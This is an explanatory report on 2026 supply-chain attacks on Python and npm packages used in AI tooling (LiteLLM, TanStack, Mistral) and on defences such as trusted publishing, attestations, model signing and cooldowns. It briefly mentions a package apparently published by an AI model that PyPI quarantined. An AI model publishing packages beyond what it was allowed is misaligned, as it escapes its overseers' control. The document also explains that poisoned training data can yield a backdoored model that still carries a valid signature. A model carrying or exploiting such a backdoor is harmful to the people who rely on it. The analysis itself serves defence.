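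According to The Hacker News, this happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC (3:08 to 4:08 a.m. Pacific time, which LiteLLM uses in its account). The pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

The release still needed approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from one physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. But earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish more often for a while, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

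At 11:39 UTC the pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI, and the container images followed seven minutes later. LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The attacker deleted the pipeline's records again. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's separate private registry.

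| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attack began | A malicious release of Trivy ran in LiteLLM's pipeline | LiteLLM leaked a master key in May and never cancelled it |
| Credential that made publishing possible | A long-lived PyPI token | A GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner |
| Who uploaded the files to PyPI | The attackers, directly | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
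| Time between theft and release | Up to five days | Eleven days |
| Malicious code in the real public repository | None | None |

Both attacks depended on a credential that still worked days after the theft. Trusted publishing had removed the PyPI token, but the owner's GitHub token was just as useful to a thief and gave access to far more.

### What the release's signatures recorded

The malicious container image carried an accurate provenance attestation. Nesbitt reports that the attestation named the lookalike repository as the source, so a user who checked it and noticed the extra hyphen would have been warned. The pipeline had also signed the image, so a user who only checked for a valid signature from LiteLLM would have had no reason for suspicion.

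LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key, which removes another secret that someone could steal. Signing without a stored key would not have prevented the October signature, because the genuine pipeline produced it.

No published analysis of version 1.107.0 appears to record whether its seven wheels on PyPI had attestations. According to Sigstore, an open source project for signing software, pipelines that combine trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub component produce attestations by default. But PyPI's figures for 2025 suggest that many trusted uploads have none. Trusted publishing accounted for more than 20% of the year's uploads, while only 17% of all uploads included an attestation.

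An attestation of the type PyPI calls "PyPI Publish" would probably not have helped. This type confirms that a file came from the project's trusted publisher (PyPI, 2026), and the malicious files did come from it.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed a mismatch, but a reviewer would have had to pick out one malicious line from several harmless differences. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the code labelled 1.107.0 on GitHub had its version number set to 1.108.0. The source distribution on PyPI matched the code from almost two hours later, except for five edited files. Four of those edits also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases, and the fifth added the malicious line.

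### Is a stolen developer account harmless?

After the March attack, some advice presented trusted publishing as a complete solution. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) singles it out among several precautions because "it eliminates the attack vector entirely". The article says that any-llm, Mozilla.ai's competitor to LiteLLM, reaches PyPI only through a GitHub pipeline and that no maintainer holds a PyPI token. It concludes that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package", and ends by inviting readers to switch to any-llm.

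The first claim is fair if the attack relies on a stolen PyPI token, since a project without tokens has none to steal. The second claim is much broader, and the October attack contradicts it, because the attacker published a malicious release using only compromised GitHub accounts.

An attacker could also take over a project owner's PyPI account and create a new token or register a different pipeline, which would let them publish without touching GitHub.

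But the October attack also shows when the claim is close to true. The attacker held the tokens of the owner and two maintainers, yet the release repository's approval rules still blocked the first attempt to change it. The attacker got past the rules only by using the owner's power to switch them off. Strict approval rules may therefore make an ordinary developer's account of little use for publishing malware, but an owner's account remains dangerous whatever the rules are. The Mozilla.ai article's conclusion depends on who can change any-llm's pipeline and its approval rules, which the article doesn't describe.

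### The case for it after October

The argument for trusted publishing does not depend on it stopping every attack. Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, sums up the argument as "Can't steal what you don't have". He advises maintainers to replace one token as soon as possible.

Trusted publishing would very probably have stopped the March takeover of LiteLLM in the form it took. The March campaign collected credentials in bulk, but if LiteLLM's pipeline had held no PyPI token, the malicious scanner would have had none to collect. Any short-lived credential it did pick up would have expired long before the attackers published their release on 24 March.

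The October attack took much more work on a single target. The attacker had to find the leaked key, explore the company's systems, build a lookalike repository and change the release settings shortly before publishing. Fewer criminals will do this than will try a stolen token, and each extra step gives the target a chance to notice the attack.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM said the attacker had needed to defeat several independent security controls. Its final account suggests the controls were less independent, because the attacker used one token to get the other two and the power to remove the approval rules. The attacker might have been able to publish the release with the owner's token alone.

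It is hard to measure how many takeovers trusted publishing prevents, because an attacker who finds no token leaves no trace of a failed takeover. Nobody appears to have compared how often attackers take over projects with and without it. The argument for it is that attackers have used stored tokens in some takeovers, such as LiteLLM in March and the later Ultralytics releases, and that maintainers only have to set it up once, which then saves them the work of looking after tokens.

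### Required reviewers

PyPI advises projects to add a review step on GitHub, so that a release reaches PyPI only after someone approves it. With that step in place, an attacker who steals one developer's token can't publish alone.

LiteLLM had a two-person approval step in October, but it failed because the attacker had more than one account. The company's pipelines could access two engineers' personal tokens, and the attacker stole them together. Requiring two approvals gives real protection only if an attacker cannot easily steal both people's credentials at once, so keeping personal tokens out of the pipelines would have made the rule much stronger.

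A genuine reviewer might not have caught the problem either. Someone approving a routine release sees the version number and who started it, but to spot this attack they would have had to check where the pipeline was getting its code and notice one extra hyphen. The review that worked in October was of changes to the release repository, where a person would have seen the altered address as the proposed change.

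### Approval from a physical device

LiteLLM's original rule, which required approval from a device in its office, was stronger than approval by a second engineer, because a remote attacker who copied a token still couldn't use a machine in a locked office.

The company had relaxed the rule only days before the attack. The attacker already had the owner's token by then and may have seen the change, but it is unclear from LiteLLM's account whether the timing was a coincidence. The original rule might not have stopped the attack anyway, since Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. LiteLLM thinks the attacker preferred to use separate accounts to leave fewer suspicious entries in the organisation's logs. The original rule would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change, which would have helped only if someone was watching for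 it.

Hardware keys for logging in are a separate measure, which PyPI recommends because a fake login page can't trick their owners into giving them away. They would have made no difference here because the attacker never logged in as the owner. The attacker used a token that GitHub had issued after an earlier login, and GitHub does not ask the holder of such a token to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes.

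### Limits on administrators

Every safeguard in LiteLLM's release process could be removed by one person's account, so the most useful improvements concern that account.

The first is to keep an owner's credentials off servers. The Agent Platform only needed to propose changes, and an account limited to that task could not have switched off the rules on the release repository. Leaking the master key would still have been a serious mistake, but the attacker would have gained far less from it.

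An organisation can also reduce the number of owners and have them do their daily work from ordinary accounts. LiteLLM went further on the day of the attack by removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure the attacker had not touched, and making that account the owner. It also decided to treat every credential in the company as stolen. Few companies could work like this for long, but keeping one rarely used owner account is realistic in the long term.

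Alerts would help if they went somewhere the owner's account can't reach, because an owner can change or remove much of what GitHub would otherwise show, and the attacker twice deleted pipeline records. The alerts would also need to get someone's attention quickly. The first change to the release settings came about an hour and a half before the malicious version appeared, while most of LiteLLM's staff were probably asleep. An email would have been too late, but an alarm that woke someone might have come in time.

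The strongest limit on an administrator is an approval that the administrator doesn't control. PyPI is working on a standard for staged previews, which would let a project upload a release and check it before the public can install it. If PyPI also required a person to confirm each release from a PyPI account, an attacker with a stolen GitHub token would have to break into that account too. The existing proposal would need a rule that prevents the pipeline from confirming releases.

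Such a rule would slow every release. LiteLLM relaxed its own approval rule because it was slowing a week of frequent releases, and other projects would face the same pressure, particularly when they need to publish an urgent security fix.

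## What do signatures and provenance attestations prove?

LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious container image of October 2026, so the image passed a signature check. The signature proved less than many users would have assumed. Users may want to confirm that a file is unchanged, that a given identity signed it, or that a given pipeline built it from a given source. Each claim needs its own evidence, and all three can be true of a malicious file.

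| Claim | Evidence | How a malicious file can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Checksum | The attacker made the file, so the checksum describes the malicious version |
| A given identity signed it | Signature | The attacker controls that identity, or the user doesn't know which identity to expect |
| A given pipeline built it from a given source | Provenance attestation | The attacker's code ran inside the pipeline, or the source was already malicious |

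### Checksums

A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, like the hashes inside a wheel. PyPI lists a SHA-256 checksum for every file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

The value of a matching checksum depends on where the user got the reference checksum. If a company's mirror held an altered copy of a package, comparing the copy's checksum with the one on PyPI would reveal the change. But when an attacker uploads a malicious release, PyPI calculates the checksum from the malicious file. People who installed the malicious LiteLLM versions in March received exactly the files that PyPI listed.

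### Signatures

A signature ties a file to a signer. Traditionally, the signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the private key produced the signature. PyPI accepted signatures of this type, made with a system called PGP, for years before removing them. PyPI reviewed the old signatures and found many that neither it nor its users could verify (PyPI, 2024). Signers also lose their keys or have them stolen.

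Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by signing with an identity, such as a particular pipeline in a particular GitHub repository. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the steps.

1. The pipeline gets a signed statement of its identity, as it does in trusted publishing.
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the statement, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
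3. Fulcio checks the statement and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the identity.
4. The pipeline signs the file with the private key, which it can then discard.

Users have to trust Fulcio to issue certificates honestly, much as web browsers trust the authorities that confirm who owns a site. Sigstore records certificates and signatures in two public logs so that people can detect certificates issued dishonestly. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it comes with proof that both logs contain it. A project can watch the logs for signatures in its name that it did not make.

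A Sigstore signature shows that the signer had access to the signing identity when they signed. An attacker who gets into the pipeline that signs a package also has that access, so their signature looks the same as a legitimate one.

### Provenance attestations on PyPI

A provenance attestation is a statement about where the file came from, signed with the same kind of signature. PyPI's version follows Python Enhancement Proposal (PEP) 740 and went live in November 2024.

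PyPI's attestations grew out of trusted publishing. Trail of Bits, which did much of the development, explains that the identity statement a pipeline presents to PyPI already describes the repository and the pipeline. PyPI can't pass that statement on to users because it is a credential, so an attestation puts the same facts into a form that anyone can check.

PyPI accepts two types of attestation and allows one of each per file. A publish attestation confirms that the project's trusted publisher uploaded the file. A SLSA provenance attestation describes the build. It includes the repository and exact version of the code, details of the pipeline, and how the pipeline made the file, according to *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* from deps.dev, a Google service that tracks open source dependencies.

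Most projects that attest their files produce only a publish attestation, because it is the default. Its certificate identifies the repository, the pipeline and the version of the code, which links the file to a source. But the statement itself covers only the upload, so a pipeline could get the same attestation for a file that somebody had built on a laptop.

Projects that use trusted publishing from GitHub with the Python Packaging Authority's official publishing action get attestations automatically. On GitLab, a maintainer has to add a signing step between the build and the upload, according to PyPI's *Producing attestations*. PyPI checks every attestation at upload and rejects any from an identity that is not a trusted publisher. An attacker with only a stolen publishing token can upload a malicious file, but cannot attach an attestation from the project's pipeline.

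PyPI had received about 20,000 attestations when it announced support for them. In 2025, 17% of the more than 3.9 million new files uploaded to PyPI carried one, or roughly 660,000 files. The rest, about five in six, had no attestation for users to check. PyPI also extended support to every build service that it accepts for trusted publishing.

### Checking an attestation

For example, PyPI's page for pip 26.3, *pip* (2026), shows that both of the release's files were uploaded through trusted publishing and carry a publish attestation, which GitHub Actions signed and PyPI verified on 2 November 2026. Neither file has a SLSA provenance attestation.

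To check the source distribution, a user would first calculate the checksum of the downloaded copy and compare it with the one on the page, which begins 6c36ae7d. The attestation applies only to a file with that checksum.

The user then looks at the publisher. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, a Python developer's blog post on snarky.ca, shows the publisher record for another package, packaging 26.0, which lists GitHub as the service, pypa/packaging as the repository and publish.yml as the pipeline file. The user has to decide whether that is the right repository, ideally using a source other than the package's PyPI page, since whoever publishes a package also writes its description and links.

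Earlier releases help with that decision. PyPI's documentation gives the example of sampleproject, a demonstration package whose releases come from the repository pypa/sampleproject. If a new version came from a different repository or had no attestation, the user would have a reason to investigate.

PyPI also provides a command-line tool that does the cryptographic check. The user gives it a file and the expected repository, and it checks both against the published attestation. Because the tool compares names exactly, it would catch a missing hyphen like the one in LiteLLM's October attestation, which someone reading the page might overlook.

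### Why installers don't check by default

pip and uv do not perform this check when they install a package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* described the situation in 2026. Python's standard lock file, which lists the exact packages a project installs, has a place to record each package's publisher, but neither installer compared that record with anything before installing. Trail of Bits was building a plugin system that would let pip do so.

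For now, the Handbook relies on reviewers, who can see whether a package's publisher has changed or disappeared when someone proposes an update to the lock file. The snarky.ca post makes the same suggestion and points out that an automatic check would not need much code. The post followed an attack in which malicious releases of a Python project were uploaded directly to PyPI. It argues that if the project had been publishing attestations, users with such a lock file would have noticed something odd.

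That argument is sound for direct uploads, which bypass the pipeline and so have no attestation, but it does not cover attacks that go through the pipeline.

A missing attestation is also a warning only if the project normally provides one, which Microsoft's agent-framework did not.

An installer could refuse a new release that lacks an attestation if the project's earlier releases all had them. Refusing every file without an attestation would block most of PyPI. The narrower rule would still cause some false alarms, for instance when a project changed build services or a maintainer had to upload an urgent fix by hand.

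Until installers check, few ordinary users will benefit directly. Attestations have mostly helped investigators after an attack, as in the Ultralytics case.

### SLSA Build Levels 2 and 3

The accuracy of an attestation depends on the system that produced it. SLSA, a public standard run by the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how well a build process protects the software it produces. Its Build track has four levels.

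| Level | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| Build Level 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. An attacker who publishes a lookalike or impostor package can't produce a record that points to the genuine repository. This protects against dependency confusion if someone checks the record.

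Level 2 does not require the platform to keep builds apart from each other, or to keep the signing credentials away from the code it is running. Level 3 does. According to SLSA, a Level 3 platform must make three things impossible:

- one build putting false entries into a cache that another build uses
- a build reaching the platform's own secrets, including the key that signs the record
- one build changing the environment of a later one

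According to SLSA, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts users' trust from every developer who can influence the pipeline to the platform. At Level 3, the platform has to generate or verify each part of the record where developers can't tamper with it.

On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared build pipeline instead of writing its own. Fewer people can then interfere with the build, but whoever controls the shared pipeline becomes a single point of failure.

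An attestation identifies the platform that built the file, but someone has to assess that platform separately to determine its security level. A user cannot tell from a valid signature and a familiar platform name alone how well the platform isolates its builds from one another.

### The worm of 11 May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The malicious code then spread to more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including packages from the French AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Researchers called the worm Mini Shai-Hulud, after an earlier worm that spread through npm in 2025.

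SLSA identifies three weak points in TanStack's setup: a pipeline job that ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions, a build cache that this job shared with the release pipeline, and an identity credential that code running in the release pipeline could reach. The attackers did not steal a long-lived publishing token from TanStack. Like the TanStack attack, the 2024 Ultralytics attack involved a tampered cache.

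TanStack used trusted publishing. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers discussing the attack saw benefits in this method but also considered it risky, because a compromised pipeline can obtain publishing rights for every package tied to its repository. This helps explain how the attackers reached 42 packages through one project.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations that correctly identified TanStack's repository, release pipeline and main branch. Nothing in these attestations differed from those on genuine releases, so a user who checked the signature, repository and pipeline would have accepted all 84 versions.

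By contrast, Mistral's advisory, Mistral (2026), traces the company's incident to an affected developer's device and reports no impact on its wider infrastructure. The worm published nine versions of three npm packages, which did no harm because they referred to a file that didn't exist. But importing the malicious PyPI release, mistralai 2.4.6, on a Linux machine started a hidden program that collected credentials. The release was available for about three hours in the early morning of 12 May, around the time the malicious guardrails-ai release appeared.

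Mistral's advisory does not mention attestations, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that the source repository had no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. Someone therefore probably uploaded the file directly to PyPI with stolen credentials. In that case, the file could not have carried an attestation from Mistral's pipeline, and a user who expected one could have noticed it was missing.

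A check for the expected publisher would therefore have passed the malicious TanStack packages, but it might have caught the malicious Mistral packages if the company's earlier releases had carried attestations.

### Did the TanStack packages have Level 3 attestations?

Several reports described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If so, the standard's most demanding build level failed against a real attack.

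The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the level attributed to them was wrong. The provenance npm generates by default reaches Level 2, and TanStack's build platform did not meet Level 3's three isolation requirements. The attack violated all three. One run poisoned a cache that another run used, the build exposed the signing identity, and the attackers' code persisted from one run to the next.

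SLSA is right that the platform did not qualify for Level 3, and the reports were wrong. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, and its argument is somewhat circular, because no successful attack can discredit a level if success proves that the platform did not qualify. But the 2023 version of the standard already prohibited cache poisoning at Level 3, so SLSA did not invent the rule after the attack.

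The reports were still right about what mattered to users, who had a malicious package with a valid signature and an accurate provenance record. SLSA acknowledges in its reply that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted pipeline, the evidence can be accurate even though "the build was not what the producer intended", and that no rule applied to the attestation afterwards can fix that.

According to SLSA, a Level 3 build platform would have blocked the attack's route through the cache. The standard does not cover the first weak point, the job that ran outsiders' code with the project's permissions. Attackers also use this weakness to steal publishing credentials, according to SLSA. With Level 3 in place, an attacker who stole a credential that way but could not reach the signing identity would have had to publish without valid provenance, so users who checked the provenance could have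 detected the malicious release.

GitHub, which owns npm and runs the pipelines, has since changed some defaults. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted jobs from modifying the cache that other jobs use, and made its standard component for fetching code refuse outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited situations unless a project opts out. GitHub says the cache change closes a common way for attackers to get from a minor weakness to publishing credentials.

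npm also introduced staged publishing in May. A project that turns it on can require a maintainer to approve each new version with a second login factor before anyone can install it, so an attacker who controls only the pipeline can't release anything alone. None of the changes that GitHub lists puts the signing identity out of reach of code running in the build, which Level 3 also requires.

TanStack removed the unsafe job, cleared its caches, fixed the exact versions of the components its pipelines use and tightened its controls on publishing.

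### Source attestations

Build provenance starts from a version of the source code and does not cover how that version came about. SLSA 1.2 added separate levels for this. A source attestation records how a change entered the code, including whether the repository's protections were active, whether the change met the review requirements and who was involved. At Level 4, the highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

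A company could accept only packages that had both kinds of attestation. An attacker who had taken over one developer's account would also need to get past a second reviewer. If an administrator switched the review rules off, as the attacker did at LiteLLM in October 2026, the record should show the gap.

Source attestations would probably not have exposed the TanStack packages. The packages' attestations pointed to TanStack's real main branch, but the malicious code came in through the cache. A user who checked would have found a properly reviewed source and a valid build record, and would still have installed the malware.

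### Independent rebuilding

Another party, which SLSA calls a rebuilder, can build the package from the same source code on its own machines and publish the result. A poisoned cache in the project's pipeline does not affect the rebuilt copy, because the rebuilder does not use that pipeline. Users who install this copy avoid the problem without having to detect it.

Rebuilding a package from source can also reveal an attack. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file, any difference between the published file and the rebuilt copy needs an explanation. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have matched the published files. The same comparison would expose a file that an attacker uploaded directly with a stolen token.

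Many builds aren't reproducible because details such as the build time end up in the file. A reviewer then has to sort harmless differences from malicious ones, as with the October LiteLLM release. Machine learning packages are often even harder to check this way, since many contain code compiled for particular processors. Rebuilding also doesn't help when the source is malicious, because the rebuilt package would contain the same malware.

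### Alerts on failed builds

Checking for releases from failed pipeline runs, the easiest of these measures, might have caught the TanStack attack soonest. Both pipeline runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. A test step had detected a problem, but the attackers' code had already published the packages using the stolen identity credential. A run that fails should not publish anything, so a new release from a failed run is a strong sign that something is wrong.

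SLSA estimates that an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert, and according to InfoQ it learned of the compromise from outside researchers. Tools that verify attestations don't check whether the run succeeded, so a project would have to set up the alert itself.

The alert works only because the attackers left the run in a failed state. According to SLSA, an attacker with full control of the code in a trusted pipeline can still produce records that look entirely normal. The alert also depends on someone responding quickly.

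Checking all this evidence for hundreds of dependencies would take users a lot of work. SLSA therefore defines a summary attestation, in which a verifier the user trusts checks the separate records and signs a single result. An organisation could have its security team do this once for each package, and installers would then only have to check the team's signature.

### How model signing works

The same questions apply to model files as to packages, but a model usually consists of many files. In June 2025 OpenSSF published its Model Signing specification, which companies including Google and NVIDIA helped develop. It defines a common way to sign a whole model.

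The signer's software calculates a checksum for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and any custom code. It lists the checksums in a manifest and signs it. It saves the signature in a separate file that is distributed with the model, so signing doesn't change the model's own files. The signer can use a Sigstore identity, an ordinary key or a certificate from a company's own system.

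To verify the model, the user's software recalculates the checksums, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the identity the user expects. If someone has altered the weights or the chat template, verification fails. For a model of several hundred gigabytes, reading every file can take minutes.

The natural signer is whoever trained the model. Since 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A company can also sign models after vetting them and have its servers load only models with its signature. This check would have helped in a case like the intern's sabotage at ByteDance, but only if the intern could not also sign files.

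The person or organisation that downloads a model is responsible for verifying its signature, as a separate step before loading it. They have to know which signer to expect. The fake Llama models on Hugging Face could have carried valid signatures from the attackers' own accounts. A check would have exposed them only if Meta signed its models and the user required Meta's signature.

A publisher's signature on a model does not cover converted copies, because the converted files have different checksums. Many people download a version that someone else has compressed or converted to another format, such as GGUF, and in thousands of repositories an automatic tool converted the weights to safetensors. Whoever makes the conversion can sign the result, but the user then has to trust that party too.

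### Why a signature cannot show that weights are harmless

A model signature covers the contents of the files, and it is equally valid whether or not the model has a backdoor. The signer may have added the backdoor deliberately or may not know about it. If an attacker slipped malicious examples into the training data, even an honest company with good security could sign a harmful model.

A fuller record of how the signer trained the model could list the code, datasets and settings, each with a checksum. An investigator who later discovered that one dataset was poisoned could then find every model trained on it. But the record would not show what those models had learned from the dataset.

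Rebuilding a package independently is the strongest check on it, but this is rarely practical for a large model. Retraining one can cost millions of dollars, and two runs on the same data usually end with different weights because of small differences in how processors carry out and order their calculations. A mismatch between the original and the copy would therefore not prove tampering.

Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing, which can miss a backdoor that responds only to a phrase the testers never try. A signature makes test results easier to rely on, because a user can confirm that their copy is the one the testers examined.

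## How much do lock files, cooldowns and fast removal reduce the damage?

PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM, telnyx and agent-framework releases of 2026 within hours, so an installer that ignored versions less than three days old would have skipped them all. This cooldown does not require users to recognise malicious code. Both pip and uv support it, whereas neither checks attestations by default. Fast removal alone protects fewer people, because a popular package can be downloaded tens of thousands of times in an hour or two.

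### How long the malicious releases were available

PyPI published timings for the two March attacks that it traced to Trivy. The October timings come from LiteLLM's timeline and Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

| Malicious release | Upload to first known report | Report to quarantine | Total time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | More than 119,000, according to PyPI |
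| telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | No total given |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | 27 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 44 min | About 49,000, according to Wiz |

LiteLLM wrote in its March notice that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI has its own records of the upload and the quarantine. Sonatype also reported on the day of the attack that the versions had been available for at least two hours.

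The October download count is less certain than the March one. Martin attributes it to Wiz, and PyPI does not appear to have published its own count.

The October container images stayed up for about two and a half hours, longer than the package. They appeared at 11:46 UTC, and LiteLLM removed them by 14:20. Wang explains that the company first had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. According to Cornelißen, the malicious images carried general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so users could receive one without asking for version 1.107.0.

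### How many installs took the newest version

PyPI used the March download count to estimate how many LiteLLM installs fetch whatever version is newest. It started from the package's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week. The malicious versions were available for 152 of the week's 10,080 minutes.

| | At 15 million installs a week | At 20 million installs a week |
|---|---|---|
| Installs per minute | 1,488 | 1,984 |
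| Expected installs in 152 minutes | About 226,000 | About 302,000 |
| Share represented by 119,000 downloads | 53% | 39% |

PyPI rounded the rate to about 1,700 a minute and the share to between 40% and 50%. The calculation assumes that installs are spread evenly through the week, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. The attack happened on a Tuesday, when traffic may be higher than at weekends, but before most of the working day in the Americas.

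At the March rate, LiteLLM would have had between 155,000 and 206,000 installs during the October attack. Wiz's figure of 49,000 downloads is 24% to 32% of that. The difference may be because fewer users were fetching the newest version by then, but the weekly total may also have changed, and Wiz may have counted downloads differently from PyPI.

### Why downloads are not infected machines

Many build pipelines start with an empty machine and download every package on each run. A pipeline that ran every five minutes during the March attack would have added about 30 downloads for one project. Scanners and mirrors add more downloads. Some people who downloaded version 1.82.7 may never have run its malicious code, because it ran only when a program loaded the gateway.

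A single download can also infect many machines. If a team built a container image during the attack, every server that later started from the image would have run the malicious code.

Martin reports that the October attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but that estimate seems to be based on the download count. When the article appeared, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. The figure of 2,500 organisations for the March theft is not a count of LiteLLM's victims, since most of those organisations lost their data through Trivy.

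### How PyPI quarantines a project

Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a suspected project except delete it, which is very hard to undo. Since then they have used quarantine, a step they can reverse, which hides a project from installers and prevents its owner from changing it (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). By the end of 2024 they had quarantined about 140 projects and restored one, after its owner removed disguised code that broke PyPI's rules.

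PyPI quarantines whole projects, so quarantining a package like LiteLLM also blocks its older, clean versions. PyPI considered quarantining single releases but put the idea off because malware in established projects was rare.

Anyone with a PyPI account can report malware through a button on the project's page. PyPI gives more weight to reports from a group of trusted security researchers, whom it calls observers. In 2024 it proposed quarantining a project automatically after reports from two observers, or from one observer and one ordinary user. Ordinary users alone could not have triggered an automatic quarantine, for example to take a rival's package offline.

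By March 2026, PyPI was using automatic quarantine, which blocked telnyx that month without an administrator's decision. This took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM, which 13 users reported. The automatic system probably had to wait until enough trusted researchers had looked at telnyx. PyPI promised a fuller account of the system but did not state its final rules in the March report.

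Later cases suggest that removal can be much faster. PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui, the package that Anthropic's model published in July 2026, within 18 minutes. In November, it stopped offering the first malicious agent-framework release in just over half an hour.

PyPI says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. A package may also be available for some time before anyone reports it. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has only one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

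PyPI also publishes each project's status in a form that other software can read. A company's private mirror could stop serving its own copy of a quarantined package if the mirror's software checks this status.

Even an instant response to reports would have left many people exposed. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, about 62,000 of the 119,000 in March and about 13,000 of the 49,000 in October came before the first report in each case.

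### Lock files with checksums

A lock file lists the exact version and checksum of every package a project installs, including transitive dependencies. An installer that uses the file fetches those versions and stops if a checksum does not match.

If a team had locked LiteLLM 1.82.6 before the March attack, its builds on 24 March would have kept installing that version, whatever the newest one was. Pinned versions protected LiteLLM's own container image in the same way.

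PyPI recommends that application developers use lock files, and lists uv, pip-compile and pipenv among the tools that create them. It warns that `pip freeze` is not a substitute, because it records versions without checksums. According to InfoQ (2026), pip 26.1 added experimental support for installing from Python's standard lock file, a feature only uv had offered before.

If an attacker adds a malicious file to an existing release, a user who has pinned only the version number may receive it, but an installer that checks the lock file's checksums will reject it. PyPI now prevents this attack on releases more than 14 days old by refusing new files for them.

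A lock file does not help if someone updates it while a malicious version is available. If a developer had updated the team's file during the March attack, the tool would have recorded the malicious version and its correct checksum. Colleagues who then installed from the file would have received the malware too.

Lock files also cover only packages installed through them. A developer who tries a library in a notebook or installs a command-line tool on a laptop usually bypasses the project's lock file. LiteLLM lost its publishing token through a scanner that its pipeline downloaded separately, using the newest version available.

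A library's lock file does not protect the people who install the library. In March, Giskard's open source users were exposed, but its own services were not.

### Cooldowns in pip and uv

With a cooldown, the installer picks the newest version that is at least a set number of days old. Willison (2026) tried this with his own package, llm. Three days after he released version 0.31, pip with a four-day cooldown installed version 0.30 instead. A new project with no release old enough fails to install, which also protects people from most lookalike packages that PyPI removes quickly.

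Nesbitt's survey, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026), found that five package managers had added cooldowns within six months. uv's setting, exclude-newer, has accepted a number of days since December 2025. Pip's version, uploaded-prior-to, appeared in January 2026 but at first accepted only a fixed date, so people who wanted a rolling delay had to update the date themselves or schedule a small program to do it. Pip 26.1 made this workaround unnecessary by adding relative cooldowns (Larson, *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"*, 2026).

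PyPI suggests setting the cooldown once for the whole machine, so that it applies to every install. This covers the notebooks and one-off experiments that lock files miss. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes a similar setting for pipx, which installs Python command-line tools. The setting works with both pip and uv.

Cooldowns and lock files work well together. The lock file keeps a project on the same versions between updates, and the cooldown keeps very new versions out when someone updates the file.

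### Which attacks a three-day wait would have prevented

The table applies a three-day cooldown to incidents with known or approximate exposure times.

| Incident | Time available | Would the wait have prevented installation? |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About five days | Only for the first three days |
| Fake DeepSeek packages, January 2025 | 29 and 8 minutes | Yes |
| Fake Alibaba packages, May 2025 | Less than a day | Yes |
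| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Yes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Yes |
| guardrails-ai, May 2026 | About two hours before researchers identified it | Yes |
| mistralai, May 2026 | About three hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Yes for pip and uv, no for the container images |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Probably less than an hour for each version | Yes |

The fake torchtriton package is the exception because it went unnoticed over the Christmas holidays. By about 28 December it was old enough to pass a three-day cooldown. A seven-day cooldown would have covered the whole attack.

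Cooldowns in pip and uv would not have stopped the attack on Trivy, since most victims ran the scanner through GitHub Actions. The attackers moved old version tags to malicious code, so checking a tag's age would not have helped either. These cooldowns also don't cover model files, because users download them without pip.

The pattern is the same on the npm package index, where Datadog Security Labs looked at two attacks, one on the library Axios and one called s1ngularity. The malicious versions were available for roughly three and four hours, so a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked both.

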